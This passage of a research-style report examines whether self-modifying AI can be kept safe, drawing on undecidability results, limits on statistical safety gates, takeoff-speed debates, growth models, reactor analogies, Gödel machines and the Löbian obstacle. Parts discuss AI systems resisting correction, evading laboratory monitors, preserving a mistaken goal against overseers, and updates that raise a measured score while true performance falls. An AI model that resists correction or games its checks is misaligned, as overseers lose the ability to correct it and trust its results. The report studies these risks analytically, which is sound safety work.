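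A different example, which is not in the preprint, shows that a weaker claim does hold. Suppose all possible programs are numbered and safety is defined as before. The operator runs the current program on the input 0, treats the answer as a program number, and builds a new version that must run that numbered program to the end before it answers anything. If the current program answers 5,000 to every input, it is safe, but its next version is safe only if program 5,000 eventually stops. No algorithm can determine this for every program number, even with full information about the current program, so the limit is structural for this operator.

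So whether we can predict the next version's safety depends on how the system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita partly agrees, saying that restricting the operator to a small set of permitted changes may remove the obstacle, though it would also limit self-improvement. A system might then keep changing and remain safe. For example, a purchasing agent might rewrite its rules for choosing suppliers every night but be unable to alter a final check that blocks payments above $100. Its behaviour might never stabilise, but every version would stay within the limit.

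Real computers are also finite, while these theorems assume unlimited time and memory. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search could in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but the search might take far too long. Chess is also finite, and he estimates that it has around 10⁴⁴ positions. Whether all possible finite configurations are safe is again undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any particular machine, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation needed, which depends heavily on what the machine runs.

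Developers test a limited number of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita shows that a sequence of versions can pass every test and still be unsafe at every stage, if each version behaves correctly only on the inputs that the next test will use. He doesn't claim this is likely to happen by accident, but it means that a perfect test record, even over many versions, doesn't prove safety. A new version may also start work before its check is complete. Developers can prevent this by keeping it switched off until they have the result.

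### Why more supervisors do not end the regress

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if a simple checker can't certify a self-modifying AI, a tower of more capable AIs, each supervising the one below, can't provide a guarantee either. A supervisor must be at least as expressive as the system it supervises, or it will have blind spots where it can't represent what the system might do. He concludes that the supervisor must then be a general, self-modifying AI too, and nobody can certify that it will go on supervising correctly. The same problem applies to any supervisor added above it. A finite tower always has an unsupervised top, and even an infinite one has no level where the question of correct supervision becomes decidable.

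The argument assumes that supervisors modify themselves, but they don't have to. A laboratory could freeze a supervisor's code and weights and keep it on hardware that the supervised system can't reach. By Rice's theorem, a frozen supervisor still couldn't give the right answer about every program, but it would have no future versions to certify.

The argument also relies on a technical sense of "expressive". A system is expressive enough if it can run any program given enough time and memory, which is true of almost every programming language. It doesn't have to be especially intelligent. A simple program can check a long mathematical proof that it could never have found. The regress is a good reason not to expect certainty from a stack of AI supervisors, but it doesn't show that the stack would fail to reduce risk. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the stack might make undetected failures harder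 to bring about.

### The limit on statistical gates

Most gates in use today measure a modification, for example by running tests, and accept it if the results look good enough, without attempting a proof. In the March preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks how much improvement such a gate can let through while keeping the total risk under control.

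At each step n, the false acceptance rate δₙ is the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe modification, and the true positive rate TPRₙ is the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the false acceptance rates to add up to a finite total, however long the system runs, so that the risk stays bounded. He also wants the true positive rates to add up to infinity, so that the system can keep improving indefinitely.

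These two aims conflict when some measurements could come from either a safe or an unsafe modification. For each possible measurement, let r be how many times more common it is among safe modifications than among unsafe ones. The true positive rate equals the average, over unsafe modifications, of r multiplied by 1 if the gate accepts and by 0 if it rejects. A standard result called Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product like this:

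TPR ≤ C·δ^β

Here C = (average of r^α over unsafe modifications)^(1/α) and β = 1 − 1/α, for any α above 1 that makes the average finite. C therefore depends on how much the safe and unsafe measurements overlap, and β lies between 0 and 1. As the gate accepts fewer unsafe modifications, it must also accept fewer safe ones.

Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe modifications form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres one standard deviation apart. If α is 3, then β is 2/3 and C is about 2.72. A gate that accepts 1% of unsafe modifications can accept at most about 12.6% of safe ones. If it accepts only 0.01% of unsafe ones, the limit falls to about 0.6%. (These and the other worked figures in the next paragraph are arithmetic from the formula.)

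If the false acceptance rate starts at 1% and falls in inverse proportion to the square of the step number, to 0.25% at the second step, 0.11% at the third and so on, its total over an endless run is only about 1.6%. But the true positive rates also add up to less than 0.46, so even if every step offered a safe improvement, the gate would accept fewer than one on average over the whole run.

Scrivens proves that the total number of accepted improvements is finite whenever the false acceptance rate δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, provided that the overlap meets a technical condition. He acknowledges that this impossibility result does not cover some slower schedules. If δₙ falls like 1/(n·ln²n), for example, the false acceptances still have a finite total, but the best possible gate may accept an unlimited number of improvements.

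For a fixed number of steps, Scrivens gives an exact ceiling. Let N be the number of steps, B the total of the false acceptance rates, and Δ the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, in standard deviations. The most that a gate can achieve is:

maximum total of true positive rates = N·Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position on the curve. The best strategy is to spread the risk evenly, which allows a false acceptance rate of B/N at each step. The resulting cut-off falls at Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ in the distribution of safe modifications.

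With B = 1, Δ = 1 and N = 100, the gate may accept 1% of unsafe modifications, so its cut-off must be about 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. That is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean of the safe modifications, and about 9.2% of them clear it. If every step offers one safe modification, the gate accepts about 9 improvements over 100 steps. Longer runs need a stricter cut-off, so the ceiling is about 33 improvements for 10,000 steps and 87 for 1,000,000. Increasing the number of steps 10,000-fold therefore yields fewer than ten times as many improvements.

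A larger separation changes the result. The first row below comes from Scrivens, and the other two are calculated from his formula with the same B.

| Separation Δ | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 | 33 | 87 |
| 2 | 37 | 430 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 75 | 2,400 | 40,000 |

Increasing the separation from 1 to 3 raises the ceiling at a million steps more than 400-fold, from 87 to about 40,000. Better measurement therefore raises this limit greatly for a run of any finite length. But for any fixed separation, the share of improvements the gate can accept still shrinks as the run gets longer. In the bottom row, it falls from 75% at 100 steps to 4% at a million.

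Developers might increase the separation by combining different measurements. If nine measurements each have a separation of 1 and their errors are independent, their combined separation is 3, because the separation of such measurements grows with the square root of their number. As with AI monitors, copies of the same measurement would not help. Scrivens points out that a group of classifiers is itself a classifier and so also has a ceiling, but that ceiling can be much higher than any member's.

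In Scrivens's model, every modification is either safe or unsafe. The two kinds overlap largely because the gate checks a short list of features instead of the whole modification, so much of this limit comes from incomplete monitoring.

Nobody knows what separation is achievable for a frontier AI system. Scrivens reports measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 across three physical systems. At 0.09, the ceiling over a million steps is about 1.6 (arithmetic), hardly better than accepting modifications at random. A total risk of B = 1 is also generous, because if every step offers one unsafe modification, on average one is accepted. A laboratory that thought a single mistake could be fatal might choose B = 0.01, which lowers the million-step ceiling to about 2 at a separation of 1 and about 4,500 at a separation of 3 (arithmetic).

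The ceiling applies only to gates that sort modifications by overlapping measurements. Scrivens also constructs a gate that avoids the ceiling by accepting only changes it proves safe within a defined set of situations.

### From undecidable to unmanageable

Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must handle every possible program, but developers can choose which programs they are willing to run. Many programming languages take advantage of this. Before a program runs, a type checker confirms that it will never, say, try to multiply a name by a date. No algorithm can decide for every program whether this will happen, so the type checker rejects anything it can't confirm, including some programs that would have worked. Programmers then rewrite those programs in a form the checker can confirm.

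Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but think this doesn't help with superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine would be written in a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. But a language that can express any program can also express simple ones, and we can tell that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless without solving the halting problem. Their better argument is that the restrictions might exclude the abilities that made people want the machine. Whether they would depends on the particular design and can't be inferred from undecidability.

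The theorem about gates is similarly limited, because it rules out only gates that are both sound and complete. As Moser and colleagues point out, a gate can be sound if it accepts only candidates that come with a valid proof of improvement. Such a gate will miss infinitely many real improvements, partly because some old programs fail by running forever and there may be no proof that they never stop, but it can still accept many others. They also show that an automatic search can be both sound and complete if it evaluates only what candidates do within a fixed time limit.

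The candidate in their proof is also a strange thing to want, because it does something useful only if the gate rejects it. If the useful behaviour comes from an ordinary program inside the candidate, the developer could propose that program by itself. A gate might reject that program too, but the theorem does not show that it must.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that Rice's theorem and a related obstacle from Löb's theorem limit recursive self-improvement but do not rule it out. Löb's theorem concerns systems that try to prove their own reasoning sound.

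These results support only a weak version of the premise that no advance check can reliably separate safe modifications from unsafe ones while allowing improvement to continue. They show that no automatic check can do this reliably for all programs if it must accept every good modification, but they don't settle whether one could accept enough good modifications to be useful. That question matters for competition as well as safety, because a laboratory whose check rejects most improvements may fall behind one that takes more risks.

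None of the theorems assumes or proves that change will be sudden, so they aren't evidence that it will be. The candidate on which a gate fails may differ from the current program in its answer to only one input. Changing one answer may make a system unsafe, and a statistical gate can let through an unsafe modification of any size. Expecting gradual change is therefore no reason to assume that advance checks will be perfect. The theorems also don't cover whether anyone could notice and correct a bad modification in time after a gate had accepted it.

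## The view that change will be gradual enough to correct

Those who expect gradual change reject the premise that a self-modification can exceed the safety margin before anyone responds. They think dangerous abilities will appear in weaker forms first, that people will find and fix the problems at that stage, and that most of the fixes will carry over to the next version. If so, the limits of advance checks matter less, because people could still correct a bad modification that passed them.

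### Weaker versions first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. Because even that version would be extremely useful, it would have transformed the economy and military power before the stronger one arrived.

Gradual change lets overseers practise on weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. For example, if an AI system that needs a person's help at two or three points to break into a bank arrives a year before one that can do it unaided, the bank has a year to learn from clumsier attacks.

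As Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AI exists. He expects weaker systems to have changed the world by then, while his opponents think something makes weak AI far less useful. Either could be right, depending on the ability. A slightly worse translator is still worth paying for, but some abilities are useless until they are complete, just as a key with one wrong cut won't open its lock. If evading a laboratory's monitors is that kind of ability, weaker systems will only produce failed attempts, which are useful warnings if anyone notices them.

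The argument is also weaker for systems a company keeps to itself. The company could develop several versions before outsiders saw any of them, so only its own staff would get practice at correcting problems.

### Whether human evolution is a good guide

Soares's main evidence for a sudden turn is the way humans pulled ahead of other animals. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replies that this happened for a reason that does not apply to AI training. An animal passes on its genes but not what it learns during its life. Humans overcame this limit through culture, which let them pass on part of what they had learned.

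Pope roughly estimates that a brain making two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution. The leap in human abilities came from preserving the kind of learning that every earlier generation had lost, and Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development that a new system could suddenly exploit.

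One of Pope's supporting points looks weaker now. He doubted that OpenAI had used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design as it used for the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest. But that ninefold gap is still tiny compared with the billionfold gap in Pope's account of evolution.

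Pope accepts that progress could become very fast in two other ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the point where they contribute more than people do, or they could seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. Both are forms of self-modification, so although his argument removes the main historical evidence for a sudden turn, it doesn't rule out the feedback loop that worries people most. He expects this loop to produce smaller jumps than human culture did, and he thinks developers can study it by experimenting on current systems.

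### Whether alignment carries over

Pope also rejects the lesson Soares draws from condoms. Every human brain starts learning from scratch at birth, so he regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs on different data. Their different behavior is unsurprising and doesn't show that a single trained system would abandon its goals when it became more capable.

Pope looks for evidence in AI research itself. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as a better balance between a model's size and its training data. He expects none of these advances to make any of the techniques fail catastrophically. He thinks ordinary engineering can fix the smaller problems he expects, though methods that depend on a model's internal structure may not transfer.

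Pope proposes testing these predictions by picking a technique and an advance at random, combining them, and measuring whether the technique works less well. He is more worried about systems that repeatedly refine their own training data. He argues that models get their goals mostly from data, so many rounds of refinement could move their goals away from human values.

Alignment might also generalise at least as far as capability, because people can judge outcomes they don't know how to bring about. Someone who could not engineer a virus can still object to a pandemic, so an AI system can learn to object to pandemics long before it learns to engineer viruses. Soares, by contrast, sees nothing that pushes a system towards the intended goal as strongly as it is pushed towards good reasoning.

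Both arguments may be right, but for different degrees of supervision. While people review each discovery, they can say what they want in light of it, so the system never has to apply its goals to situations far from its training. A system that generates ideas, judges them and builds on the best ones on its own will keep getting into situations that nobody thought of during training. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons this way, with roughly the same brains.

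On this account, the dangerous transition comes when people let AI systems judge ideas as well as do the work. As of September 2026, people still set the research priorities at OpenAI, so most of the reassuring experience so far comes from before that transition. The transition could take a couple of years, but that would help only if people used the time.

### Slow adoption

Another reason to expect gradual change is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. They have to redesign jobs, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Slow adoption could also slow AI research by limiting the revenue or investment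 developers need to buy more chips.

But a laboratory can use AI in its own research without waiting for other firms, as Anthropic does when it uses Claude heavily to write code. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate in the "narrow" capabilities that help improve algorithms than in the broad capabilities that the rest of the economy needs.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also disputes that general superintelligence would soon follow the automation of AI research. He argues that a system can't become good at most things without practice on real problems, which takes time. This is a good reason to doubt that such a system would quickly learn to run a hospital, for example. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the system would quickly learn to hack, because a computer can supply much of the practice. Slow adoption is therefore better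 evidence about the economy than about what might happen inside a laboratory.

### The growth equation

Much of the dispute about speed comes down to one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^q

Here A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent q measures how strongly existing capability helps produce more. If q is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before. If q equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If q is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A grows without bound in finite time.

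Suppose q is 1.5, k is 1 a year and A starts at 1. Then A = 1/(1 − t/2)², with t in years. The first doubling takes about 0.59 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years, and A grows without limit as t approaches 2.

Something would stop any real system before it reached infinity. But long before that point, even perfectly smooth growth can become too fast for overseers to correct. With a safety margin of 8, they have until A reaches eight times its value at the warning to make a correction. The table shows how long that takes when k is 1 a year.

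| q | Warning at A = 1 | Warning at A = 16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 3.7 years | 14.6 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.5 | 1.3 years | 0.3 years |

Overseers who need six months to respond are quick enough in every case except the last. When q is 1.5, they become too slow once A passes about 6.7 at the time of the warning, without any sudden change in the curve, the margin or the overseers.

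*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes one way to derive q, from a model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI systems do research as well as people. A is then the efficiency with which they use computing power, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. This gives:

q = 1 + λ − β

λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. For example, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.2 would give the q of 1.5 above.

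The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to finish one version before using it to build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this rules out infinite growth in a finite time unless the time per version shrinks towards zero fast enough. That seems unlikely because, although an agent may be able to rewrite its instructions in seconds, pretraining a better model takes months and a new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades. According to the paper, growth could plausibly accelerate while automation shortens each cycle, continue at a fast exponential rate, and then level off.

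This is only partly reassuring. If the same example has exactly one new version a year, and each adds A^1.5 to the previous version's capability, A, then capability goes from 1 to 2, 4.8, 15, 76 and 740. It never becomes infinite, but the fifth step is a 9.7-fold increase, which exceeds a margin of 8. Even a plain speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

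### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or more chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their preprint, dated September 2026, gives this condition:

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They put the capability gain at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining term must then exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

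Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. The gain needed to reach the threshold, compounded over the same 16 points, is roughly tenfold. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

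The fourfold figure comes from a survey and is very likely too high. The gain in research is probably smaller still, because research needs more than labour. But 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If that estimate is right and research inputs still only triple, this report calculates that the threshold falls to between 7% and 8%, below the estimated 9%. Because the conclusion could change depending on which published estimate is used, it is weak evidence that the danger is distant. In a note on METR's website, two of the preprint's authors call the calibration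 "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The argument for very fast growth depends on having a great many AI systems that can do research. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought describes companies running thousands or millions of AI systems, each as good as a top human scientist. He says perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

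Suppose the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips available for experiments stays the same. If the speed of research is proportional to the square root of researchers times chips, research goes about 32 times faster. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and the chips are already busy, research goes no faster. Better researchers might ease the chip shortage by discarding more bad ideas before testing them, but nobody knows how much this would help.

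Past data have not settled how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that two of them, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this and got inconclusive results. Whitfill and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, have called for experiments. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

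AI researchers might also run out of easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents are taking only the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder describes a METR test based on a public project in which people had made a small language model train 33 times faster through 82 improvements. Six AI models started from a late, highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made little further improvement.

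Even if AI rapidly improves one part of the work, overall progress can stall. If two stages of training each take half the computing, and AI improves only one of them, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then meets a bottleneck. A spurt that ends by itself is less worrying than endless acceleration, but it could still exceed the safety margin.

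### Gradual on average

People who think the limit is structural can accept much of this and still expect one decisive step. Suppose capability grows a thousandfold over ten versions. That could happen through ten doublings, each well within a margin of 8. It could also happen through nine 1.5-fold steps and one 26-fold step, which would be too large for anyone to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the decisive step might be small, if it took a system from almost being able to resist correction to being able to do so.

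Those who expect gradual change can reply that a jump may be possible without being probable, and that the other side needs a reason to expect one. The two best reasons so far are the human case, which Pope has weakened considerably, and the feedback loop, whose strength remains uncertain.

Some evidence would count clearly against the gradual view. By Christiano's definition, the view is wrong if world output doubles within one year before it has doubled over a four-year period, though by then it might be too late for the finding to help anyone. Earlier signs would be a gain in research productivity well above 15% per index point, or tests of the kind Pope proposes showing that ordinary advances in capability often break alignment techniques.

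It is hard to say what would count as evidence against a sharp turn, and Soares himself cannot say beforehand which advances would change his mind. A fair test might be a series of versions for which AI systems chose the research directions and did most of the work. If each version improved no more than its developers had forecast, and its safety training held, that should lower anyone's estimate of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares could still object that all of these versions were built while people were able to correct them.

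No measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will eventually run away. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this depends on how growth relates to capability at every later level, and that near the borderline a small measurement error changes the answer. It suggests requiring laboratories to report how long each cycle of improvement takes. Overseers would also need to know how much capability each cycle adds, to compare it with the safety margin.

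## The view that self-modification can be kept within checkable limits

Changing the structure of a system might remove a structural limit that closer monitoring cannot. Developers could build systems in which very large or very fast changes cannot happen, or permit only changes whose effects somebody can check beforehand. The system would still modify itself, but within limits its designers set in advance. Supporters of this view accept that no check works for every possible modification, but reply that developers don't have to allow them all. Engineers already use this approach to manage the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, which could otherwise outrun any human response.

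### How delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in a reactor, the nucleus releases more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The power stays level if each generation of neutrons is as large as the one before, and grows if each is larger. How fast it grows depends on how much larger each generation is and on the time between generations.

Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning they come out at the moment of fission. According to *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, a page from a training handbook, a generation of prompt neutrons takes about 0.00005 seconds. If all neutrons were prompt, a 0.1% increase in neutrons per generation would double the power every 35 milliseconds, faster than any operator could respond, and multiply it almost 500 million times in a second.

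But a few neutrons arrive late, from the decay of the fragments that fission leaves behind. For uranium-235 they make up 0.65% of the total, by the figures in *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, another page of the handbook, and their generations take about 12.5 seconds on average. The average generation time is then:

0.9935 × 0.00005 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.081 s

With the same 0.1% excess, fewer than one in a hundred of the neutrons slow the reaction more than a thousandfold, so the power now takes roughly a minute to double.

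This works only while the reaction depends on the late neutrons. Training material from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, puts the critical excess at about 0.7%. Above it, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain growth. At an excess of 0.75% in uranium-235, they make each generation about 0.1% larger, and the doubling time falls back to about 35 milliseconds. As the excess rises smoothly from 0.1% to 0.75%, the operators lose the minute they had to respond. The remedy is to design and run the reactor so that it stays below the threshold, because better instruments would not help them.

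Some research reactors cross the threshold on purpose, in short pulses. They can do this because their fuel has built-in negative feedback, sustaining the reaction less well as it heats up. If a reactor is 0.1 percentage points above the threshold and each degree of warming lowers the excess by 0.01 points, it returns to the threshold after warming 10 degrees, without anyone having to notice or decide anything. Feedback can also speed up a reaction, as boiling in the cooling water did in the Chernobyl reactor.

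An AI laboratory could copy both methods by imposing a waiting period between versions and having a training run stop automatically when the model scores far above its forecast. But the comparison is weak in several ways. Physicists have measured the delayed fraction for each fuel (for plutonium-239 it is 0.21%, about a third of the uranium figure), so designers know where the threshold lies. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a self-modifying AI system. The delay in a reactor is also fixed by physics, whereas much of the delay in AI development comes from slow experiments and human decisions, which laboratories are trying to speed up. Finally, a self-modifying system, unlike reactor fuel, might remove whatever slows it down, unless that mechanism is beyond its reach.

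### Gödel machines

The strictest limit allows a modification only after a proof that it is an improvement. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, a utility function that scores outcomes, and a set of axioms about its hardware, its own code and its environment. While this program runs, the machine also searches for a proof that switching to some new program now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it switches. The new program may replace any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

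The comparison with further search stops the machine from accepting the first small gain it finds. If a mediocre rewrite would block a much better one that the machine would have found an hour later, the machine cannot prove that switching now is better, so it keeps searching.

This gate is sound only relative to its axioms. Suppose a purchasing agent's axioms state that one supplier always delivers within two days. The agent could then validly prove that it should delete its list of backup suppliers. The firm would discover that the axiom was false when the supplier went bankrupt. Nobody has a complete and correct set of axioms about the outside world, so a proof about utility in the world is only as reliable as the axioms it uses.

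Useful proofs are also very hard to find for systems whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. The recent Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, is named after the Gödel machine but uses executable tests instead of proofs to judge each candidate, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. This makes it practical but also subject to everything that can go wrong with tests.

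### The Löbian obstacle

Even with correct axioms, a system that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor as capable as itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Suppose the present version reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. It is considering a successor that also reasons in T and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The present version can't foresee every proof the successor will find, since the point of a successor is to find new ones. To approve it in advance, the present version has to prove this about each action the successor might take:

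if T proves "this action is safe", then this action is safe.

Anyone who trusts T believes the statement, but Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that T can prove a statement of this form only if T can prove "this action is safe" outright. So the present version gains nothing from its trust in the successor's reasoning. It also cannot adopt the statement as a general rule for all sentences, because it could then apply the rule to "0 = 1" and, by Löb's theorem, prove that 0 = 1.

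One approach is to build each successor to reason in a weaker formal system than its predecessor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A version that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈. After ten successions the chain reaches T₀, and a version that reasons in T₀ can't approve a successor in this way. Each version would also lose some of the previous version's power to reason, even though self-modification is supposed to improve the system.

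Careless ways of restoring trust cause a different failure, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss as the procrastination paradox in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). In the paradox, a system must press a button at some point, but will leave this to its successor if it can prove that the successor will ensure that it is pressed. If every version relies on the next in this way, the button is never pressed.

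The obstacle matters most for a system that has to justify its successors entirely from within. People trust ordinary arithmetic without a proof from inside arithmetic that it is sound, and they could extend this trust to a machine. For example, a laboratory could keep one proof checker outside the system and use it, unchanged, for every version. The checker would not need to prove its own reasoning sound, because the staff would already have decided to rely on it. However, the checker could never improve itself.

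### When an agent keeps its goals

Proofs protect a goal only if the system keeps using that goal to judge its modifications. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) finds that whether a rational agent would choose to rewrite its own goal depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent has the goal of keeping costs low. If it judges each possible future by whatever goal it would have by then, it can succeed easily by rewriting its goal to "any cost is fine". If it judges by its current goal but ignores how a rewrite would affect its later choices, it may change its goal by accident, because it sees no harm in doing so. If it judges by its current goal and also foresees how a rewritten version would behave, it will keep the goal, because a version indifferent to high costs would spend more, which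 is a bad outcome by the current goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only in this last design.

Harmless here means that the agent keeps the goal it was given, good or bad. Such an agent would preserve a mistaken goal just as carefully, and would have a reason to resist people who tried to correct it. The result is also about ideal agents with an explicit utility function. As Moser and colleagues point out, it takes the evaluation of outcomes as given, though that may be the hard part. Developers who train a language model can't choose how it weighs its own future in the way this analysis allows.

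### Limits on time and the number of candidates

A less ambitious approach is to check a program's behaviour only within fixed limits, instead of proving things about everything it might ever do. The theorem that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete depends on programs having no time limit. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be both if a developer fixes three numbers in advance: how long each candidate may run, how many candidates the gate will consider, and how long the system may take to produce each one. The gate then tries every candidate and picks one that scores higher than the current version, if there is one. It always finishes and never picks a candidate that fails to raise the score.

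A candidate can defeat an unlimited gate by running it and then doing the opposite, but this fails when each candidate's running time is limited. If there are 100 candidates and each can run for up to an hour, the gate may need 100 hours. A candidate that tries to run the whole gate first will still be running when its hour is up, so it scores zero.

However, the guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score while the true score falls. The version below has ten tasks. The true score is the number of tasks the program eventually gets right, and the measured score is the number it gets right within the time limit.

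| Accepted updates | Right in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the system produce one slow answer quickly and stop producing another slow answer entirely. The gate registers the gain but not the loss, because a late answer already counted as a failure. Checking each task separately for regressions would miss the loss for the same reason, even though the example involves no deception.

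This is a very pure case of drift, and it has a simple remedy. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for everyday speed and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one, which would reveal late answers and any loss of them. They leave open how much drift could build up if the system learned when the longer evaluations take place. The developer also has to know which part of the evaluation to extend. More time would reveal slow answers, but not, say, a growing willingness to flatter the user if none of the tasks measured that.

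### Small steps with a proven bound

Scrivens avoids the limit on statistical gates by using a gate that measures how far the new version is from a previously verified one. A neural network's weights are a list of numbers, so the distance between any two versions of the same network can be measured, like the distance between two points on a map.

Let m be the verified version's margin, meaning how far it stays from failure. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how much the behaviour can change for each unit of change in the weights. The gate accepts a new version only if its distance from the verified one is less than

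r = m/L

Suppose a robot arm running a verified controller never comes closer than 0.2 metres to an obstacle, and each unit of change to the controller shifts the arm's path by at most 10 metres. Then r = 0.2/10 = 0.02. Any controller within 0.02 of the verified one shifts the path by less than 0.2 metres, so the arm can't reach the obstacle. The gate only has to measure the distance between the two controllers, and it never accepts one that is unsafe for the movements that were checked.

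This directly addresses the worry about discontinuous change. Within the radius, the arm's path cannot jump by more than the margin, however odd the new controller is. Like the delayed neutrons, the bound makes a class of sudden changes impossible, so nobody has to catch them.

But the permitted region allows little change to each weight, especially in large networks, because small changes to many weights add up. If 10,000 weights each change at random by a typical amount s, the total distance is about 100 times s (the square root of 10,000 is 100). To stay within 0.02, the typical change to each weight must be below 0.0002.

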